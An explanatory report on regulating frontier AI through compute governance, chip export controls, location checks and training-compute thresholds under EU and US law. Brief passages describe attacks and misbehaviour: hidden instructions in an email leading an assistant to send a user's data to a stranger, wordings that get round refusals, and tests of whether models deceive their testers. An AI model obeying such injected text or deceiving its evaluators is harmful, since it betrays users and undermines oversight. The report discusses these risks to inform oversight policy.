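# Regulating Frontier AI through Compute Governance, Safety Standards and Lessons from Deployment

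## Why frontier AI is hard to regulate and what the three tools are for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer questions across the sciences and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official standards and reporting duties that governments apply to these models and to the few companies able to build them. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers in late 2025.

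Proposals for regulating these companies often include three tools. Compute governance lets governments monitor or restrict the computing power ("compute") that developers need. Safety standards are written, checkable statements of what a developer must do or a model must achieve to count as acceptably safe. The third tool is sharing what people learn about models once the models are in use.

### The life of a model

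Developers begin with pre-training. They run an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but works poorly as a product, so the developer trains it further, using examples and feedback, to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Along the way, staff save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. The developer then deploys the model, or puts it to use, usually inside the company first and then with outside customers, and continues to update it afterwards.

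All of this consumes compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total number of operations, as distinct from the speed of the chips, to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute is the total used to make a model, and inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but with hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute many times over. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which improves results by using more inference compute without adding to training compute.

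Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how the stages run in practice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, early signs in training worried staff enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. Six weeks after internal use began, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public and would give it to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, although its own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what follows from the results) did not require it to.

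The model also continued to change after April. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that the institute tested a newer version about a month later. In three of ten attempts, that version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

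A regulator could step in at any of these stages. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed duties that start as notification requirements and become approval requirements as the risks grow. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had earlier suggested tests partway through training and new assessments after release.

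| Stage | What the developer does | What a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Secures chips and designs the training run | Notice of the run; in time, a risk assessment or approval |
| Pre-training | Builds the model's general abilities | Protection of the weights against theft; usage reports from data centres |
| Later training | Shapes behaviour, saves snapshots | Tests on partly trained copies |
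| Testing | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The results, and access for outside testers |
| Internal use | Puts the model to work on its own research and code | Regular summaries of uses and risks |
| Release | Opens access to customers, or publishes the weights | Conditions on access, or a licence |
| Updates | Improves the model, adds tools | Repeat assessments and reports of incidents |

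### Three problems from 2023

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues has 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They define a frontier model slightly differently from the definition above, as a highly capable general model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The "could" matters because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into law.

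Anderljung and colleagues set out three problems. One is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can jump. Early models in the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and later ones could suddenly do it. Sceptics reply that the jump comes from the scoring, because marking answers only right or wrong makes steady improvement look like a leap. Anderljung and colleagues answer that success or failure is often what matters, since a self-driving car that nearly avoids a crash has still crashed. That seems the better argument for a regulator, though finer measurements might still give some warning.

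Unexpected capabilities also appear after release. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things it cannot do alone. Testers cannot try every task and every tool in advance.

Mythos Preview is a recent case. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that its developers did not explicitly train it to hack; the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the AI Security Institute also saw a jump. The institute had already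 been recording rapid progress in this field for years, so the size of the change was more unexpected than its direction.

The next problem the white paper raises is that deployed models are hard to make safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusals. Attackers also hide instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, which can make an assistant sorting someone's inbox send their data to a stranger. Another difficulty is that the same ability often serves good and bad ends. Carlini and colleagues note that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer who sees a request for help with a flaw may be unable to tell whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

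Frontier AI is also hard to regulate because of proliferation, the spread of capabilities beyond the company that created them. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but very little to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, when a competitor reproduces the model, or when someone steals or leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Reproduction takes longer. An outside group needed about two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody was harmed by that, and the white paper says the same about some of its own examples.

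The problems make one another worse. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that looks harmless, and someone finds a way to make it dangerous six months later, the developer cannot recall it. This is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for development, deployment and after deployment, and thought it was not enough to regulate AI only where it enters sensitive settings such as policing or power grids.

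*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the same three problems and adds that the risks are inherently difficult to assess and that developers do not follow best practice in managing them. Unlike the other four, this last problem concerns the conduct of companies, which could fix it without any scientific advance.

### What developers know and regulators do not

Customers, researchers and journalists examine AI products once they are on the market, with or without the maker's approval, but systems used only inside a company get no such outside scrutiny. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often run versions without the trained refusals for their own research, and may let them change code or start new training runs. A regulator has no independent way to find out which of these systems exist or what they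 do. Regulators need this information to oversee the systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

The law has started to address this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to build other models. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither specifies what information about internal models developers should disclose. The paper proposes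 that companies report, among other things, how long these models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Kwon and Casper add that SB 53 provides no independent way to check the summaries.

Disclosure can only reveal what developers themselves know. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's admission that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. A regulator with every file the company held on February 24 would therefore not have learned of that behaviour.

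### From building blocks to tools

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier AI. The first is a standing process in which AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives write safety requirements and keep revising them. The second is registration and reporting, supported by audits and whistleblower protection, to show regulators what companies are building. The third is a set of mechanisms to get companies to comply with the standards. These range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can impose fines, to requiring a licence to deploy a model or perhaps even to develop one. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and they thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also worried that premature rules would become rigid, that regulation can entrench the largest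 firms, and that a regulator short of expertise may end up serving the industry it oversees.

Compute governance, safety standards and lessons from deployment are easier to tell apart by the question each helps answer, since they do not match these blocks one for one.

Regulators use compute to decide which developers to watch because a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins. Dangerous capability would be a more direct guide, but as Belfield observes, people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even its release. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, therefore works as a first filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that it should be used only as one. Regulators can also use compute to restrain developers to some extent, because frontier training needs large numbers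 of scarce chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate these chips only if they submit to oversight.

None of this sets out how developers should behave once the regulator is monitoring them. A safety standard does that by specifying what to test for, who does the testing and which results should stop a release. Only experience with the model in use can show whether the standard was any good.

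### One imaginary model

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron in a run large enough to cross the legal threshold, and notifies the regulator before starting. The regulator now knows the company, the data centre and the date, but not yet whether Heron will be dangerous. It asks how the company will protect the weights from theft. If the company had not notified the regulator, reports of chip use from the data centre might have revealed the run.

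Once training ends, the safety standard applies. The developer must test how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and deceive its testers, and must let outsiders test it too. Heron turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four grades of assessed risk, ranging from models that need no extra restrictions to models that should not be deployed. Heron belongs in the grade for models with some severe risks and some safe uses, so the developer checks its customers' identities, limits their ability to retrain the model, and closely monitors how they use it.

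Four months after release, a customer connects Heron to a new software tool, and Heron breaks into a practice network that it had failed to break into in every test. The developer notices, restricts that use and reports the incident. Other companies test their own models with the same tool, and the standards body adds it to the required tests. If the developer had published Heron's weights, the report would still have helped everyone else, but the developer could not have restricted how people used the model.

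A year later the company builds a successor that is more capable than Heron but takes less compute to train, partly because of better methods and partly because the model reasons for longer over each answer. Its training compute falls below the threshold, so unless somebody has revised it, the regulator never receives a notice.

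## What makes computing power governable

In the Heron example, the regulator could learn of a training run from the company's notice or from a data centre's reports of chip use. Both work because training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, which somebody has to buy, house and power. Compute governance uses that fact to influence which AI models companies build and under what conditions.

Compute governance overlaps with industrial policy. A government that subsidises a chip factory usually wants jobs and a secure supply, and has no view about which models people will train on the chips. If it also reserves some of the chips for safety research, it is governing AI through compute as well. Compute governance differs from rules on AI uses mainly in timing. Those rules apply once somebody uses a model for a task such as hiring or policing, whereas compute governance can begin before the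 model exists.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, said they disagreed about which policies were desirable. Part of their case concerns the limits of rules on how models are used. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially after a theft or a leak. A model can also do widespread harm from a place that no regulator would call sensitive, including its developer's offices. They conclude that regulators also need some control over development, and that compute is the easiest part of development to control.

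### The argument, premise by premise

Besides computing power, building a model takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once it is published. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people have rights to privacy and free association, which limit how closely a government may track them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because large-scale compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These properties matter only while the most capable models need a lot of compute, and the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling.

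Large AI computing facilities are detectable because of their size. The 2024 paper's example is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such facilities can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had shown that this works for an AI supercomputer. It is harder to determine what the chips are computing, because neither satellite pictures nor electricity readings reveal this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering behind these proposals, points out that climate simulation also draws heavy power, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

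The quantities are now far larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a December news item, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power draw per chip in the Amazon example, that is around a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, reported second hand, but if it is roughly right, it supports the premise about detection, since an outside firm could estimate the amount of hardware even though many of its owners had reason to keep quiet about it.

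The same number weakens the case for excludability, the claim that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. The claim is true within a single data centre, where the owner can disconnect a customer and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one user occupies it. Between countries, it depends on whether sellers obey export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries that they could not import. Ansari quotes Belfield's 2024 judgement that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant", which is hard to reconcile with a million chips.

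The case for quantifiability is stronger, though there are questions about which chips to count together and who counts them. Anyone with access can count chips, and each type has a known speed. An American rule of November 2026, described below, applies when the total processing performance that a data centre provides to certain customers exceeds 12 million units, or roughly 750 H100s. The rule treats separate data centres as one if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies this way of calculating the total as a key issue for companies to comment on. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check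 these.

The last premise is that the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print very fine circuits, it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. According to Belfield, many steps in AI hardware have only one to three manufacturers, while each controlled item in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. These shares date from 2020 to 2023. Ansari still considers advanced manufacturing concentrated, but reports sharply different assessments of China, from being "generations behind" in some key segments to making chips that approach recent Western designs.

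Most of the argument depends on this last premise, because a government needs a small number of suppliers on whom to impose licences, serial numbers or location checks. But the policy itself may make the premise less true. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, excessively strict export controls can speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry.

### Visibility: registers and customer checks

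Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build) and enforcement (making sure rules are followed). The simplest tool for visibility is a register of large clusters, which are large groups of chips that work as one system. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, any company that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to tell the federal government that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, but not what the company was computing.

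The American duty to report to this register lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the register is otherwise only a proposal. Ansari takes the episode as evidence that officials can run such a scheme, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something. Spreading training across many small sites could also weaken cluster registration.

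Belfield proposes an additional check. The largest data centres would send auditors regular, anonymised reports of use, and the auditors could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve the puzzle in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work itself.

A register of owners misses the many developers who rent computing power. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers, which rent out this power, verify who their customers are before serving them, as banks must. In Ansari's account of these "know-your-customer" schemes, the provider verifies the customer's identity, the business's ultimate owners, its key staff and its intended use of the compute. Egan and Heim then propose that the provider add up the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed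 fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The main gap is that each provider sees only its own share of what a customer rents.

Part of this is now law. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners (quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). But data centres must check whether a customer has a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to identify customers about to train a very large model. An American start-up planning a reckless training run would easily pass the November checks.

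### Allocation: export controls

Allocation can also mean helping people get chips, for example by subsidising them for researchers who do defensive work. In practice, export controls are the strongest instrument. An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, for a licence, and BIS grants or refuses it based on the chip, the destination and the buyer.

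American export policy has moved back and forth. BIS began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* laid out a tiered worldwide licensing system and, for the first time, controls on the weights of certain closed models. Four months later, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy on licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

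In November BIS tightened the restrictions again with a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies to the chips, which is a more exact account than news reports that describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot freely switch chips bought for one purpose to another.

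The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw an increased risk of diversion. It exempts buyers based in the United States from these requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, a deadline that AIAIAI.FYI puts at February 17, 2027. The rule also formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights.

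SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them abroad. If so, the rule would push training, the activity that compute governance is mainly meant to monitor, into China, where American officials can see least of it.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 3 the last of the necessary lawmakers had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. In early December none of these measures was law, and H200 sales were still possible case by case.

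Export controls are a blunt tool for AI safety because they sort buyers by nationality. They restrict Chinese companies' access to chips but not American companies', however well or badly each tests its models. Defenders would say that the controls are meant to protect national security, and that slowing a rival also gives more time for safety work. That may be true, but Sastry and colleagues make a different case for allocating compute, which is to steer chips towards beneficial and defensive uses.

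### Enforcement: checks built into the chip

A licence to export chips to Malaysia achieves little if nobody knows whether the chips are still there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips, make companies report signs of diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further methods, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the Senate version, which would give exporters 180 days to add the location checks and require them to tell the department if a chip turns up somewhere other than its licensed location.

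The bill leaves open how to check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and "pings", in which the chip answers a signal. The ping method rests on simple physics. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, at speed *c*, so the chip can be no further away than

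*d* = *c* × *t* / 2.

If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

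In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) says that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Given the demonstration and a published cost estimate, "infeasible" looks like the weakest part of the industry's case, but "untested" is fair, at least for millions of chips in customers' buildings.

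More ambitious designs would have the chip count its own operations, or stop working when a licence expires. One published design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and its own allowance of computation. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks are too small to hold the defences they would need against tampering.

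### What engineers could build, and when

Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement) and rates how close each is to use. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without building anything, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms have two ratings, depending on the version. The table shows a selection.

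| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; coarse monitoring of electricity use; customs data; physical inspection; suspending cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on companies' reports |
| Near term: engineering work, no new science | Know-your-customer checks; location checks in software; a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | Counters for operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of what a training run did; off-switches in hardware |
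| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed cryptographically; limits built into chips on how many can work together |

Deployable software has distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, using only signals such as power draw and network traffic. But those tests assumed that customers were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically measured the software's accuracy when they are.

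The main finding is that computing power is easier to govern nationally than internationally. A national regulator can do a good deal with billing records, inspections and reports because it has legal power over the companies involved. Governments that distrust each other need proof that does not rely on anybody's word, and the mechanisms that would supply it are in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop chip-level controls and another 4 years before enough chips carry them. If work began today, enough chips would have the controls between 2032 and 2034, and by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for anyone to impose the design.

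Ansari usefully relaxes the requirement that chips resist tampering. No chip will withstand a state with its own semiconductor laboratory, though a commercial firm avoiding paperwork has far fewer means. But even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

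### Caps and international regimes

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set limit, whereas a compute threshold adds duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide cap, called a Compute Pause Button. One of its eight authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Governments would agree on the cap and on chip production quotas, and manufacturers would build counters into chips to halt them at their limit. Sellers and cloud providers would check their customers, and inspectors would compare a global chip registry with data centre logs. An expert panel would revise the cap as training methods improved.

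They prefer a cap on compute to a ban on models that fail safety tests because tests can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for, and because a cap applies before the model exists. However, a cap would also stop large training runs that would have turned out harmless. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready to deploy. A cap enforced through licences and inspections could start sooner, but it would depend on cooperation from the governments and companies it was meant to restrain.

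Belfield's international plan would give countries an incentive to regulate frontier AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulation and share the benefits of the technology among members. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique number for every chip and a registry, then add random audits of who holds the chips, and only later add features to the chips themselves. Export controls would be less blunt than they are today, because a country could qualify for chips through its conduct. Belfield, who is also a main author of the 2024 paper, acknowledges that there would be much less reason for the plan if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. Ansari describes such international proposals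 as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation.

### Objections

Cloud customers include hospitals, newspapers and political campaigns, and requiring providers to monitor them could lead to routine surveillance. Sastry and colleagues list the threat to personal privacy first among the risks. They propose exempting small-scale computing and monitoring only industrial quantities, which no private person rents. Supporters can add that providers already keep billing records of who uses which chips and for how long. This is a good reply while the checks are limited to such basic information, but it weakens the more the checks examine what customers are computing. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

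Companies also worry about secrecy. A competitor or foreign intelligence service could infer something about a company's plans from the location and size of its cluster, and a government register would put this information about every company in one place. Proponents suggest using hardware that can verify a fact about a computation, such as its total size, without exposing the code or the data. This technology is mostly not ready yet. The relevant feature of the H100 does not work across many chips at once, while a frontier training run uses thousands. For now, governments that want the information will have to protect it by limiting who can read it and penalizing leaks.

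The most politically important objection to systems that can disable chips remotely is that they would let the few states that control the supply of advanced chips, above all the United States, shut down another country's data centres. Countries with little compute of their own would be subject to rules they had no part in writing. Ansari reports a proposal to require consent from all or most of a group of governments before anyone could use this power, but nobody has worked out the details.

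The American location bill, by contrast, does not require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading it as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause answers the objection to disabling chips, but it does not address the leverage that comes from deciding who may buy them, a decision on which the five countries added in November had no vote.

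Finally, an agency can do only what the law allows. BIS issued the November rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The argument for skipping advance notice is that it would have given companies months to move chips before the rule applied. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements to rent chips to Chinese companies were legal. Sastry and colleagues favour compute governance but ask for procedural safeguards on every control and regular reviews of which hardware it covers.

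The defence bill matters partly because a statute would give these powers a firmer legal basis. But export law covers what leaves the country or is transferred abroad, so it gives officials little power over an American company that trains a model in the United States with chips bought there. The federal cluster register did cover such companies, but it depended on an executive order that lasted fifteen months.

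## How a training compute threshold works

Export controls largely miss companies that train frontier models in the United States, but laws in California, New York and Illinois now cover them. The EU's AI Act also covers them if they offer their models in Europe. All four laws use a training compute threshold to determine which developers take on extra duties, such as telling a regulator about a model or publishing how they manage its risks. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and ten times higher, 10²⁶, in the three states.

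*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the threshold as an "initial filter". It separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly do not. Crossing it does not mean that anyone has found the model dangerous, so tests of the model itself then help decide which safeguards it needs. Developers above the threshold may train models of any size as long as they meet the duties.

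Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they pose. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and proceeds to a full study only if it does. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be.

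### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute *C* with one multiplication:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about 4 operations per parameter, because the software calculates two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one to carry the error back to earlier layers.

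The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* should count only the parameters used per token. The formula also omits some computation that depends on how much text the model processes at once, but this amount is negligible for large models.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, is a convenient historical example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

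6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would still leave Llama above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A developer can instead start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (utilisation). One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ operations. With 10,000 of the newer H100s at the same utilisation, a company would cross 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks and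 10²⁶ in about eight months.

### What belongs in the total

The calculation for Llama covers only pre-training, but European law also counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model's abilities before deployment, such as by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it must add up the compute that went into each. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision.

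The developer can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and publicly available synthetic data. It can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a method in which one model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate another. This looks like the most important exclusion. A company could distil a capable small model from someone else's very large one, and count only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any private data for it with the large one. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a developer distils its own model, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life.

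Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's error, describe pre-training. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for a large model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep recounting if fine-tuning counted.

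The second reason now holds up least well. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Heim and Koessler already acknowledged in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training could be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU's broader count now seems better, though it makes compute harder to tally.

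The three state laws also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but do not mention synthetic data or prescribe a method for estimating compute. There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute for them to adopt, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. The choice of method hardly matters for a run far above or below the threshold, but a developer planning to stop just short of 10²⁶ has some room to choose the method that suits it.

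### When somebody else modifies the model

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so regulators have to decide when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The number of parameters normally stays the same, so by the formula above, a modifier crosses this threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

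A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold as its cutoff instead. For an original model above the EU threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier that exceeds its cutoff must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models above the threshold, but its technical documentation need only cover the modification.

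The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. That is true, but small changes can matter too. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes very little compute, far below the one-third threshold. Because the threshold is only "indicative", the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed the risk, but it gives modifiers no other threshold to check against.

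American legislators have handled fine-tuning differently. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one once someone used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it. SB 53, which California later passed, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute on a frontier model, which seems to leave out a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model. New York copied this wording, but Illinois did not, and its law is less explicit on this point.

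### The EU's line is a presumption

*Article 51*, the European Commission's official online text of that part of the AI Act, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations after the amendments of July 2026. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classifies it as a model "with systemic risk".

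The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate their chips before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before pre-training begins. In the notice, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and explains its method.

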